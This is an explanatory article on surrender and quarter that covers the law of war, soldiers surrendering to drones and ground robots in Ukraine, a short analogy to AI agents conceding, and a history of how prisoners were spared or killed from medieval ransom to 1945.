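# Surrender to Autonomous Weapons and AI Agents: How an Opponent Can Concede and Be Spared

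## Surrender, quarter and autonomous weapons

Surrender is the act of ceasing to fight and submitting to the enemy's authority. A single soldier, a garrison or a whole state can surrender. The laws of war have protected people who surrender for more than a century, and for most of that time someone from the enemy side was usually present to accept the surrender. Drones and armed ground robots have changed this. A drone can corner a soldier far from anyone able to take him prisoner, and some weapons keep attacking with nobody watching.

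On 9 May 2023 a Russian draftee, named as Ruslan Anitin in Fox News' *Russian soldier surrenders to drone*, was alone near the eastern Ukrainian city of Bakhmut with Ukrainian drones above him. One of the drones carried explosives, and its crew was about to use them. According to the drone unit's commander, Yuriy Fedorenko, whose account McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych report in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*, the soldier threw his gun aside, raised his hands and signalled that he would stop fighting. The pilot, who reportedly felt sorry for him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender. He followed it, dodging a mortar on the way. Fedorenko adds, in Ukrinform's *Russian soldier surrenders to Ukraine’s drone near Bakhmut*, that the man's own side was firing at his back. At the Ukrainian position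 he knelt and took off his helmet and flak jacket, and soldiers drove him away in a Humvee.

Nearly all of this comes from the side that captured him. The video has cuts and music, CNN did not see the raw footage, and Anitin gave his interview with a guard present. Still, the order of events is clear enough, and four separate things had to go right for him to live:

1. He had to decide to yield.
2. Somebody on the other side had to see the signal and understand it.
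3. The force aimed at him had to stop.
4. Somebody had to take control of him and keep him alive afterwards.

These steps can be called decision, recognition, restraint and custody, and one can easily happen without the next. A soldier may wave at a camera whose feed nobody is watching. A crew may notice the wave just after the drone has released its grenade. Or the crew may see the wave and hold fire but have no troops close enough to collect the soldier, who remains exposed to the next drone. At Bakhmut, the pilot recognised the surrender through his camera and held fire, but custody required a handwritten note and men in a trench.

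Fedorenko was not quite right to call the capture probably unprecedented. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), a guide from the Geneva research centre DCAF, mentions Iraqi soldiers who signalled their surrender to a low-flying American drone in 1991. In that case too, ground troops had to land and fetch them.

### What counts as surrender

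Quarter is the old word for sparing the life of an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight. A person has the legal status of *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", when surrender, capture, wounds or shipwreck has taken him out of the fighting, and the law then protects him from attack. An unconscious person has this status without signalling anything.

Custody means effective control over people who have surrendered, and the duty to protect and care for them. The US Marine Corps teaches it as a list of tasks, reproduced by Jasutis and colleagues: search, tag, report, evacuate, segregate, safeguard. Of these tasks, a small drone can do the reporting. The captor is the side that receives the surrender, whether or not it can physically hold anyone, and in law that side is a state. Under article 4 of the regulations annexed to the *Convention (IV) Respecting the Laws and Customs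 of War on Land* (1907), known as the Hague Regulations, prisoners are in the power of the enemy government, not of the individuals or units who capture them. Anitin therefore legally surrendered to Ukraine, although headlines said he surrendered to a drone. The enemy government must also house, feed and clothe prisoners as it does its own troops.

A soldier who has dropped his rifle but not yet arrived in custody is not yet a prisoner of war. For the soldier who followed the drone, that interval lasted the whole walk. Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, explains that the ban on attacking people *hors de combat* exists partly to cover this interval.

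The historian John Lynn distinguishes surrender by individuals, by military units and by states. In *Leaving the Fight*, he argues, while admitting he lacks precise figures, that most prisoners of war never chose to surrender. Their commanders or their government surrendered for them, or the enemy overpowered them or picked them up wounded. When a unit surrenders, the commander decides and the ranks have to comply. Besieged garrisons are the most common historical example; another is the surrender of about 93,000 Pakistani soldiers to the Indian Army in 1971. A state surrenders when it stops fighting and concedes victory. Japan did so in writing aboard the USS *Missouri* on 2 September 1945, but such explicit declarations are rare, and most treaties that record a defeat don't use the word "surrender".

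Several other ways to stop fighting look like surrender but have different consequences. A retreating soldier has not surrendered, so the enemy may lawfully keep shooting at him. A deserter has left his own army, but he has not surrendered until he gives himself up to the other side. Ukraine runs a telephone hotline for Russian soldiers who want to desert and surrender. A truce is a pause in the fighting, often for talks, and is traditionally associated with the white flag. Jasutis and colleagues point out that the flag traditionally signals a wish to communicate and does not necessarily mean surrender. In a ceasefire or an armistice, the two sides agree to suspend the fighting, and both can keep their weapons. If an armistice has no fixed end, the Hague Regulations let either side start again after giving the agreed warning. Someone who has surrendered, however, loses his protection if he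 starts fighting again.

These distinctions are fairly clear for a soldier but less clear for a state. Lynn counts both an armistice and a unilateral withdrawal from the war zone among the five forms that state surrender can take.

### The basic rules

The rules either protect a person who has surrendered or forbid armies to adopt a policy of leaving no survivors.

Article 23(c) of the Hague Regulations forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms, or has no means of defence left, and has surrendered "at discretion", meaning without conditions. Article 23(d) forbids declaring that no quarter will be given.

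Seventy years later, states widened both in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Article 40 goes beyond declarations and prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or conducting hostilities on that basis. The last prohibition may matter most for machines, since a force could fight on that basis without anyone giving the order aloud, by sending out weapons that never stop for a surrender.

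Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. There are three ways to qualify:

- being in the enemy's power;
- clearly expressing an intention to surrender;
- being unconscious, or too badly wounded or sick to defend oneself.

All three apply only if the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. What counts as a "clear" expression of intent to surrender is a hard question with its own legal tests, and it may be the hardest one for machines.

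Under Article 41, captors must also release prisoners they cannot evacuate because of unusual combat conditions, and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A captor therefore may not kill a prisoner for lack of somewhere to hold him. Article 37 protects captors by forbidding perfidy, which means inviting an enemy's trust in legal protection, for instance by pretending to surrender, in order to kill, injure or capture him. Camouflage, decoys and other ordinary tricks remain lawful.

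A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) studied which rules bind everyone through the settled practice of states. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) lists the results. Rule 46 repeats the ban on denying quarter almost word for word. Rule 47 forbids attacks on people *hors de combat* and adds the shipwrecked to those protected. Both rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states, so they also bind rebel groups.

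Rule 47 covers persons "who are recognized as" *hors de combat* but omits the treaty's "should be recognized". Read alone, it would excuse an attacker who did not recognise that someone was *hors de combat*, which is an awkward result if the attacker has sent a weapon that cannot tell a raised hand from a raised rifle. Article 41 also prohibits the attack if the attacker should have recognised the person's status.

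### Autonomous and remotely operated weapons

With remotely operated weapons, such as the drones over Bakhmut, a human at a distance decides on each attack. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

A landmine is the crudest example of an autonomous weapon, though some people would not count it because it hardly "selects" anything. Once a soldier has buried it and left, a footstep sets it off, whether the person is charging or walking forward with his hands up. Customary law permits mines despite this and places duties on the people who use them. According to Henckaerts's summary in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, armies must take particular care when they use mines, record as far as possible where they put them, and clear them or make them harmless when the fighting ends.

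When someone tries to surrender to a remotely piloted drone, the pilot can still change their mind during the attack, as the pilot attacking Anitin did. An autonomous weapon will recognise a surrender and hold its fire only if its designers built in both abilities. Jasutis and colleagues stress that humans, not AI, fly the drones Ukraine uses to collect surrendering Russians, and that an AI system doing the same work would first have to be able to interpret the signs of surrender.

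Press reports often blur the distinction between autonomous and remotely operated weapons. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, an armed Ukrainian ground robot. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* connects the capture with "autonomous systems" but a paragraph later describes the robot as remotely operated. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) describes the men as surrendering to "an autonomous combat machine". The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes what is evidently the same incident as a surrender to a remotely piloted vehicle.

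Part of the confusion is understandable, because the robot does use AI and, according to Futurism's *Sir Render*, identifies targets by itself. But a machine can identify targets autonomously without deciding whether to fire at them. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a ground robot that drives itself for almost 20 kilometres while its crew watches for mines and Russian drones. Its ability to steer itself also has no bearing on who decides to shoot.

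Publicity accounts for some of the rest. The video of the January capture came from DevDroid, the company that makes the robot, and footage of a robot seldom shows its operator. It is also easy to misread "without infantry" as "without people". The OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robots Capture Enemy Position Without Infantry* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes AI-powered robots and drones capturing a position "autonomously". RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the same month, tells readers not to worry about Terminators yet and includes a photograph of a soldier driving a ground robot by remote controller. Headlines can also leave out the soldiers who take the prisoners. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier explains that troops behind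 the robot covered the Russians with their weapons and led them into captivity.

In 2026, the vast majority of robots on both sides of the war in Ukraine were still remote-controlled, according to *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026). In October, Kyiv announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians in one operation with ground robots (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). Those robots were also remote-controlled, according to *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026).

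Human control of a weapon does not guarantee its targets a chance to surrender. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes a five-man Russian squad that never heard the robots whose operators killed them, so the men had no time to decide whether to surrender. The trend is towards less human control, at least in the air. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) contrasts the Ukrainian captures with Russia's "increasingly autonomous" one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike. If such a drone picks its own target in the last seconds of flight, it will not stop for raised hands unless somebody has programmed it to detect them.

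### The same steps for a state and for a software agent

A state that surrenders goes through the same four steps, with more people involved in each. On the decision, Lynn writes that early losses can harden the will to fight, because the dead seem to demand a victory, and that losses wear it down only later. The signal may be a formal instrument or a treaty that never mentions surrender. Restraint means that whole armies stop fighting, including units that have not yet heard the news. Disarmament, and perhaps occupation, takes the place of custody, and the loser has to live with whatever the winner does next. The people who decide are also seldom the people who must stop shooting, a difficulty that Anitin, alone in his trench, did not have.

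An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Here, it is competing with other agents, say over a price or in a war game. There may be nobody to kill, so the broader word "concession" fits better than "surrender". A concession gives up some or all of what the parties are fighting over in order to end or limit the conflict, and surrender is its most complete form. An agent can concede only if its available moves include a way to do so; a program that cannot resign will play on however badly it is losing. Its rival must also recognize the message as a concession, not as noise or a trick, and then stop pressing. A rival has no reason to stop if its objective rewards only further gains.

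Custody has no obvious counterpart for AI agents, which have no bodies to lock up or feed. The closest equivalent would be reliable control over what the loser has handed over and what the winner may still do to the loser. Two competing agents probably cannot provide that control for each other, so the platform they run on or their owners would have to provide it.

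## How quarter was given and refused, from medieval ransom to 1945

Soldiers spared defeated enemies long before any treaty required it. They did so under a series of practical arrangements that each protected some people and left others out. Each arrangement also needed a means of enforcement, whether money, a promise, fear of retaliation or officers willing to punish their own men. Lynn traces today's rules from a code that medieval knights kept among themselves, through the agreements about prisoners that European states made with their enemies from the seventeenth century, to the Hague and Geneva Conventions. He covers only Western land warfare, partly because the modern law grew mainly out of it, though not all the practices began there.

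### Ransom

In the early Middle Ages, victors commonly killed the men they beat and enslaved the women and children. The historian John Gillingham, in *Surrender in Medieval Europe* (2017), links the end of this practice to the decline of slavery. Women and children came to count as non-combatants, and captors could now ransom knights. Surrender, once shameful, could be sensible and even honourable, though this depended a good deal on rank. *Chivalry treatment of non combatants* (2020), a blog post, notes that the common soldier was now in more danger than the rich man, whose family could pay.

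The monk Orderic Vitalis had heard that about 900 knights fought and only three died when Henry I of England beat Louis VI of France at Brémule in 1119. He attributed this to armour, fear of God and fellowship in arms. He did not mention ransom, but he wanted to present Henry's war as just, and a profit motive would have weakened that case.

To be ransomed, a beaten knight gave his word to a particular captor, who in return had to spare his life. The captor could then hold him, sell him to someone richer, or let him go home on parole, meaning on his word of honour, to find the money. Lynn describes soldiers sharing ransoms within their units, and kings taking a growing interest in the proceeds.

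The most valuable captive of the Hundred Years War was King John II of France, whom the English took at Poitiers in 1356. His ransom was three million gold crowns. He went home to raise it and left hostages in his place, including his son Louis. When Louis broke his word by failing to return, John went back to London, where he died in 1364. Few captives honored their ransom terms so strictly, but a knight who defaulted could expect lawsuits and public disgrace, and nobody would take his word the next time he was captured.

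Ransom was for people with money. An archer had nothing to offer, and he had little reason to spare a knight who would not have spared him. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen killed French knights whom an army of knights would probably have captured. Custom also recognised *guerre mortelle*, war to the death, in which nobody could claim quarter. Lynn observes that men intent on lucrative prisoners fought less effectively, so commanders sometimes ordered them to take none.

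Agincourt, in 1415, is the best-known failure of the ransom system. Henry V's army had beaten the first French lines and held many prisoners when Henry, fearing a fresh attack, ordered his men to kill them. Some captors refused, and a chronicler on the field thought they minded losing the ransoms more than they pitied the prisoners. Henry gave the job to his archers instead. Captives of the highest rank, such as the duke of Orléans, survived, but nobody made a reliable count of the prisoners killed. Ransom had given the captors a reason to keep their prisoners alive, but it didn't protect the prisoners from a king who thought he was about to lose the battle.

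Muslim armies ransomed and exchanged prisoners before western Europeans did. The Qur'an tells believers to release captives after the fighting, either as a favour or for ransom, although many jurists held that a ruler could also execute or enslave them. The British military lawyer G. I. A. D. Draper speculated in the 1960s that western Europe had adopted ransom from Islamic practice, by way of Byzantium.

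From the late eighth century, the Abbasid caliphate and the Byzantine Empire held regular prisoner exchanges on the river Lamos, in what is now southern Turkey. The historian al-Tabari describes the exchange in 845, which freed more than 4,000 Muslims. Soldiers of both empires lined the banks, and each side released one prisoner at a time. A Muslim and a Byzantine crossed the river at the same moment, so neither side had to trust the other for longer than one crossing. But the caliph al-Wathiq had his officials ask the Muslim captives whether God had created the Qur'an, and leave behind anyone who gave the wrong answer.

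### The honours of war

By the later seventeenth century, European rulers controlled their armies more tightly and had largely taken over the ransoming of prisoners from individual captors. Lynn (2025), in *The Honors of War in Early Modern Surrender, 1650–1789*, describes how states established ransom, parole and exchange for all ranks. A common soldier who could never have paid his own ransom might now be ransomed or exchanged by his government.

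The usual form of surrender in this period was the capitulation of a besieged fortress. The governor and the besieger negotiated written terms that settled what would happen to the garrison and the townspeople. If the defenders had fought well, they might receive the honours of war, which meant they marched out, typically under arms with drums beating and flags flying, and rejoined their own army instead of going to prison. Marshal Boufflers earned these terms at Lille in 1708 after holding out for months against the duke of Marlborough and Prince Eugene of Savoy. In return for getting a fortress without having to storm it, the victors accepted that they might have to fight the same garrison again.

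A garrison's claim to quarter depended on when it surrendered. Once the besiegers' guns had opened a "practicable" breach, a gap that infantry could climb through, an assault came next, and by custom a garrison that forced one lost its claim. Daly (2022), in *Surrender*, reports that Louis XIV's governors surrendered when the breach became practicable or earlier. *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century* describes how military colleges across Europe taught the methods of Louis's engineer Vauban, so both sides knew much the same methods and a competent governor could judge roughly when his walls would fail.

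The arrangement held mostly because governors feared an assault. Vo-Ha's *The Wages of Fear* gives fear a central role in combat in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and a governor whose wall had been breached had good reason to be afraid. When imperial troops stormed Magdeburg in 1631, they killed most of its people. Haarlem had surrendered to the Spanish in 1573 after a seven-month siege, but they still executed most of the garrison. Even for the period after 1650, Lynn writes of a "culture of carnage" alongside the politeness.

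Napoleon's governors resumed the practice of fighting on after their walls were breached. Daly connects this with the British assaults on Ciudad Rodrigo, Badajoz and San Sebastián in 1812 and 1813. At Badajoz, the British lost thousands of men in a night and then sacked the town. Custom allowed them to kill the garrison, but they took most of the surviving French soldiers prisoner. They instead robbed, raped and killed the Spanish inhabitants, who were supposedly Britain's allies.

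### Exchange, parole and the Dix–Hill Cartel

A cartel was a contract between enemies that set how they would exchange prisoners, what a man of each rank was worth, and what a paroled soldier could do. Each government kept to it mainly because the other held some of its men.

States did not always want such contracts. Lynn notes their absence between 1789 and 1815. In May 1794, France's revolutionary Convention went further and decreed that its armies should take no British or Hanoverian prisoners. French soldiers, who unlike the politicians in Paris would soon have to fight these enemies again, mostly ignored the decree.

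The last major cartel for exchanging prisoners was made during the American Civil War. In July 1862, the Union general John Dix and the Confederate general D. H. Hill agreed to exchange prisoners man for man or by a table of equivalents, in which a captain was worth six privates, a colonel fifteen and a commanding general sixty. Each side would release its prisoners on parole within ten days of capture. Those left over after the exchange would also go home, but they could not take up arms until their side had released an enemy in return.

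The weak point was parole, which relied on prisoners keeping a promise not to fight until they were exchanged. Ulysses S. Grant paroled nearly 30,000 Confederates when Vicksburg surrendered in July 1863, and many of them soon returned to the ranks without being formally exchanged, according to American Heritage's *Hallowed Ground*. It was hard to prove that a particular man had broken his parole, and such violations made the other side less willing to release more prisoners.

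But the cartel collapsed over which prisoners counted as soldiers. Lynn (2025), in *The American Civil War and Its Aftermath*, identifies the Union's decision to enlist Black men as the turning point. The Confederates treated captured Black soldiers as escaped slaves and refused to exchange them, and the North responded by ending all exchange and parole. In August 1864, Grant opposed exchange on military grounds, saying that every exchanged Confederate immediately became an active soldier again. Historians still argue about how much each motive mattered. Grant resumed exchanges early in 1865, by which time the Confederacy had agreed to exchange Black prisoners.

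In the meantime, both sides had to keep the men they captured, and neither had prepared for it. About 45,000 Union soldiers were held in the stockade at Andersonville in Georgia, and nearly 13,000 of them died there, mostly of disease and hunger. Parole was used on a large scale once more at Appomattox in April 1865, when Grant sent Robert E. Lee's whole army home on its word. University of Virginia's *New Book Explores the Chaotic Finish of the Civil War* quotes the condition that the government would leave the men alone as long as they kept their paroles and obeyed the law. Grant hoped that mild terms would persuade the other Confederate armies to surrender too and would prevent a guerrilla war.

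### The Lieber Code and Fort Pillow

While the cartel was breaking down, the Union army issued the first modern code of conduct for troops in the field. Francis Lieber, a Prussian-born jurist, drafted it, and the War Department published it in April 1863 as General Orders No. 100. According to an essay on captivity from FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, two of its main points are that prisoners belong to the capturing state, not to the soldiers who took them, and that the state must feed, shelter and treat them. Lieber also barred prisoners from paying ransom to their individual captors, which ended the medieval practice, at least on paper. The Hague Regulations later adopted the principle that prisoners are in the government's hands.

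Lieber forbade troops to refuse quarter out of hatred or revenge, and made it a capital crime to kill an enemy who was already disabled. But a commander "in great straits", whose own survival made it impossible to take prisoners, could order his troops to give no quarter. The modern treaty instead requires captors in this position to release their prisoners. Lieber also relied heavily on retaliation. Troops known to give no quarter could expect none, and if the enemy enslaved captured Union soldiers, the Union could answer with executions. In July 1863, Lincoln publicly threatened to execute one Confederate prisoner for every Union prisoner killed in violation of the laws of war.

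The threat was nine months old when Nathan Bedford Forrest's cavalry overran Fort Pillow in Tennessee on 12 April 1864. About half the garrison was Black, and Forrest's men killed many of the Black soldiers after they had stopped resisting. By the usual estimates, around two-thirds of the Black soldiers died, compared with about a third of the white ones. Lynn treats the massacre as a refusal of quarter to Black troops specifically, and the difference in death rates is hard to explain otherwise, since both groups were defending the same fort. Lincoln's cabinet discussed reprisals, but the government carried none out. Killing Confederate prisoners who had nothing to do with Fort Pillow would have invited the Confederates to kill Union prisoners in return.

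### The prisoner of war camp

After the Civil War, long confinement replaced exchange as the normal fate of a Western prisoner of war. Germany held 380,000 French soldiers in January 1871. In the First World War, between 7 and 8.5 million men became prisoners, about one in seven of all those mobilised.

The new arrangement covered every rank and rested on the Hague Regulations and later the Geneva Convention of 1929. The Red Cross kept card indexes of captives, and neutral inspectors visited camps. The threat of retaliation still did much to enforce the arrangement, because every large army had many of its own men in enemy hands. FPRI describes an industry of interrogation and labour camps in the First World War, and suggests that either the prisoners' usefulness or the fear of reprisals kept most of them reasonably safe. Conditions varied a lot, and hunger and disease killed many, but soldiers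 captured on the Western Front faced more danger before reaching a camp than inside one, and those who reached one usually survived the war.

### Killing prisoners on the Western Front

For *The Politics of Surrender*, the Canadian historian Tim Cook (2006) read soldiers' letters, diaries and memoirs, and transcripts of interviews that the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation recorded with more than 600 veterans in the early 1960s. Dozens of those veterans described killing German prisoners or seeing others do it, but the seventeen-hour radio series for which they were interviewed included none of these accounts. Soldiers had written openly about such killings in letters to their parents and wives, and a battery's trench newspaper printed a joke about them.

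Cook concludes that Canadian infantry frequently killed prisoners, in almost every battle from 1915 to 1918. He gives no total, because the army counted the killed prisoners with the other dead. He also stresses that the Canadians captured at least 42,000 Germans who lived, more than ten times the number of Canadians taken prisoner.

It is now difficult to describe prisoner killings by the British and Canadian armies as episodic or isolated, as other historians had done. For a doctoral thesis, also from 2006, Paul Hodges read British soldiers' letters, diaries and memoirs. He found that one in four of the accounts based on long front-line experience contained at least one eyewitness report of a prisoner killing. A later comparison of the two armies added unit war diaries, after-action reports, operational orders and training manuals, and put the share for British soldiers closer to one in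 two. It documented scores of separate incidents, each with between one and several hundred victims. Canadians and Scottish regiments appear in these incidents more often than their numbers would predict.

These figures are shares of written accounts, so they don't measure a surrendering German's chance of survival. Several men may describe the same killing, and soldiers who wrote at length may not have been typical. The figures do show that a front-line soldier had a fair chance of witnessing such a killing. The military historian Richard Holmes thought that no more than half of those who tried to surrender reached the rear alive, but Cook, who repeats the estimate, admits that nobody can check it.

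The two studies largely agree about motives. The main one was revenge, for a brother or friend killed minutes earlier or for an atrocity the men had only heard about. A rumour that the Germans had crucified a Canadian with bayonets fed the desire for revenge, though the Canadian commander Arthur Currie investigated and concluded it was false. Some soldiers gave practical reasons, since prisoners needed guards and ate rations. One of the largest massacres of German prisoners took place at Hooge in June 1915. According to a soldier from a neighbouring unit, the Royal Scots shot all of their captives, about 300 men, after an officer told them to share their food with them. Others killed because they had met, or heard of, false white flags.

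Some soldiers killed prisoners because an officer had told them to. The earliest British order to take no prisoners that historians have found came from the Dorset Regiment in May 1915, after a gas attack. Nearly all the others date from the eve of the Battle of the Somme, in the summer of 1916, or later. Neither study found a policy of refusing prisoners set by the high command. But three days before the Somme, the British chief of staff, Launcelot Kiggell, instructed all ranks to keep using their weapons until the enemy had shown beyond misunderstanding that he was surrendering. Kiggell meant this as a warning about tricks, but it also gave an excuse to anyone who wanted to kill surrendering men. The army put it into a training manual in 1918.

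British law, as set out in the army's own manual, forbade killing men who had surrendered, even when prisoners slowed a commander down or ate his supplies. Hardly anybody enforced this rule. After the fighting at Thiepval in September 1916, the battalion commander Frank Maxwell wrote in his official report that his men had killed practically every German they saw, including some who had put up their hands and offered their watches. He evidently did not expect to get in trouble for reporting this. Two sergeants of the Border Regiment faced charges for cruelty, one for cutting off a German's head with a shovel, but neither study found a court martial simply for killing a prisoner.

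### Between the raised hands and the rear

Nearly all these killings happened between the moment a German soldier offered to surrender and his arrival at the prisoner cages a few miles behind the front. Cook found no sign that Canadians harmed prisoners after that point, and guards at the camps in Britain shot captives only in isolated cases.

The first danger in surrendering was bad timing. A man who stood up too early was standing in the middle of a firefight. A machine-gunner who fired until the Canadians reached him and then raised his hands had waited too long, because his captors had just watched him kill their friends. Many Germans therefore went down into their dugouts and stayed there until the fighting had moved on. This was risky because attackers often threw grenades down the steps, but men who came out in a group an hour later met calmer enemies.

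The second danger was misunderstanding. Soldiers expected a surrendering man to be unarmed, raise his hands and shout "Kamerad". Many prisoners also offered a watch or held out a photograph of their children. At Hill 70 in August 1917, a German who seemed to be giving himself up walked towards Allen Hart's section with his rifle still in his hand, perhaps dazed by the shelling. The Canadians couldn't tell whether he was frightened or about to attack. One of them shot him. They had no way to carry him out, so they shot him again, and Hart regretted it for the rest of his life.

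Prisoners then had to walk to the rear. A unit that had just taken a trench expected a counterattack and could rarely spare an escort. A single guard with ten prisoners had to cross ground littered with loaded rifles, and his fear of them was sometimes justified. During a failed gas raid in March 1917, fifty or sixty German prisoners overpowered the Canadians who were holding them. Prisoners without an escort ran into the second and third waves of the attack, whose job was to clear out any Germans the first wave had missed. Shellfire from both sides killed more of them. After Passchendaele, officers of a Canadian brigade that had captured 245 Germans counted 42 bodies along a single track.

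Small things could decide whether a prisoner lived. At Passchendaele, a cut-off Canadian section drew straws for who would shoot two lost Germans. Before anyone fired, a runner brought news that another unit was coming to relieve them, so they left the two men where they were. At Amiens in 1918, an officer proposed killing a group of kneeling prisoners because there were too many rifles lying about. A private, William Breckenridge, suggested using them as stretcher-bearers, and the officer agreed. Prisoners quickly learned to pick up a wounded Canadian if they could find one.

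Cook infers from this that, whatever the law said, a soldier on this battlefield usually became a prisoner only when his enemy accepted him as one. The later comparison of the two armies finds this exaggerated, since the British could hardly have captured so many Germans if it had been the usual practice. Both may be partly right. Most offers of surrender succeeded once a position had clearly fallen and the captors felt safe, but in the first minutes acceptance was up to the individual captor.

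### The Eastern Front and the Pacific

The Second World War tested these arrangements much harder. *Surrender in a War of Extremes, 1937–1945* (Lynn, 2025) concludes that treatment of prisoners on the western European front broadly met the standards of the 1929 convention. On the Eastern Front, the Germans took 5.7 million Soviet soldiers prisoner, and 3.3 million of them died.

Unlike the men killed at the Somme, most of the 3.3 million died after their surrender had been accepted. German units did shoot many soldiers who tried to surrender, and had orders to shoot captured political officers, but most of the prisoners died later of hunger, cold and disease, in open enclosures and on forced marches, or were handed over for execution. Most of the deaths happened in the camps, where prisoners in 1918 had been safe. Germany could keep prisoners alive. The postwar tribunal in Tokyo calculated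 that about 4 per cent of British and American prisoners died in German and Italian hands, against nearly 58 per cent of Soviet prisoners on Lynn's figures. German officials used the Soviet Union's failure to join the 1929 convention as a pretext, but the main reason was that Hitler's government was fighting a war of extermination in the east and did not want these prisoners to survive.

In the Pacific, quarter broke down on both sides. Japan had treated its Russian prisoners well in 1904–05, so its refusal of quarter was not a long-standing custom. By January 1941, however, the army's Field Service Code forbade soldiers to live on in the shame of capture, and men trained to despise surrender had little respect for enemies who surrendered. The Tokyo tribunal put the death rate of British and American prisoners of the Japanese at 27 per cent. After April 1942, Lynn writes, the Japanese took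 few prisoners, and once the Americans understood what happened to men the Japanese overran, they gave no quarter either. FPRI gives more weight to Japanese soldiers who pretended to surrender and then attacked, and says that for nearly two years many American units stopped asking the enemy to surrender.

The few Japanese the Americans captured were excellent sources of intelligence. Their commanders had never told them how to behave as prisoners, because they were not supposed to be taken alive. Most would answer almost any question, so American officers had reason to want more prisoners. On Okinawa in 1945, American forces dropped millions of leaflets urging the defenders to surrender. Most of the defenders fought to the death or killed themselves, but more than 7,000 came out and lived.

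## Why captors spare and soldiers yield

There are four common explanations of why captors give quarter. They may want to save their own soldiers' lives, since an enemy who expects mercy gives up sooner. They may fear for their own people in enemy hands. They may have a use for the captive. Or law, discipline or conscience may stop them from killing him. Usually several of these reasons apply at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Knowing this matters more now than it used to, because the first reason doesn't apply to a force made up of machines, which has no lives of its own to save.

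### What each explanation predicts

If captors spare prisoners to reduce their own casualties, they should be most careful when they have a lot of fighting left to do, because killing prisoners makes the next position harder to take. News of mistreatment travels fast, and according to *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (Morrow 2001), soldiers who hear it tend to fight on even when their position is bad. Canadian infantry on the Western Front don't fit this explanation very well, since they killed prisoners from 1915 onwards, with years of war ahead of them. Germany fits it even less well, since it began letting prisoners starve in 1941, when it still had most of the Soviet Union to conquer.

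Reciprocity predicts that two enemies will treat each other's prisoners about equally well or equally badly. Soldiers expect this too. Morrow quotes a German who watched the SS massacre nearly 300 Russian prisoners and concluded at once that the Russians would do the same to captured Germans. Both sides treated prisoners terribly on the Eastern Front, though not equally so. Between 15 and 33 per cent of German prisoners died in Soviet hands, well below the rate for Soviet prisoners in German hands. The Pacific war fits this prediction less well. American troops there often gave no quarter, but the United States kept to the treaty for the few Japanese who reached its camps, even though Japan did not do the same for Americans.

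If the captive's usefulness protects him, captors should look after prisoners in proportion to what they can get out of them. Medieval ransom worked like this, but German mines in the Second World War at first did not. The Nazis treated Soviet prisoners in the mines so badly that they eventually had to feed and house them better, and shorten their hours, to get any useful work done. Captors who need labour have a reason to keep some prisoners alive, but also to work them to death if there are plenty more.

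If law and conscience are why captors spare prisoners, a captor who accepts the rules can be expected to follow them whatever the enemy does. Iraq and Iran had both joined the treaties protecting prisoners of war before they went to war in 1980, but both broke them on a large scale.

Self-interest can't explain why captors kill some prisoners. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) opens with one such case. At noon on 15 August 1945, Japanese officers at Fukuoka listened to their emperor announce the surrender on the radio. They then took seventeen captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. The war was over, so the killings couldn't save Japanese lives or deter more air raids, and Japan's own soldiers would soon be at the Allies' mercy. A 1942 act that made bombing Japan a capital crime gave the officers a legal pretext, but it is hard to see what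 they wanted other than revenge. A tribunal later sentenced the colonel in charge to death, and General MacArthur commuted the sentence to hard labour for life.

### The captor's dilemma

In 2004 the historian Niall Ferguson tried to explain prisoner taking using economics. He asked why German and Japanese soldiers fought on long after they had lost the Second World War, when the German army of 1918 had given up fairly quickly. He argued that soldiers in the later war found it much harder to surrender and live, and that their resistance ended only when the Allies started to encourage surrender through psychological warfare.

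*Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing* (Dollery and Parsons, 2007) sets out Ferguson's reasoning and criticises it. Ferguson gives four reasons for a captor to accept a surrender: the prisoner may have information, he can work, he can serve as a hostage, and treating him well may persuade his comrades to surrender too. He gives two main reasons to refuse: the man may be bluffing, and even if he is sincere, escorting him to the rear is dangerous and leaves fewer soldiers at the front.

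In what Ferguson calls the captor's dilemma, the soldier who accepts a surrender takes the risk himself, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of his army, which will face an enemy more willing to give up. Shooting the prisoner makes him safer but puts the rest of his army in slightly more danger.

Ferguson compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

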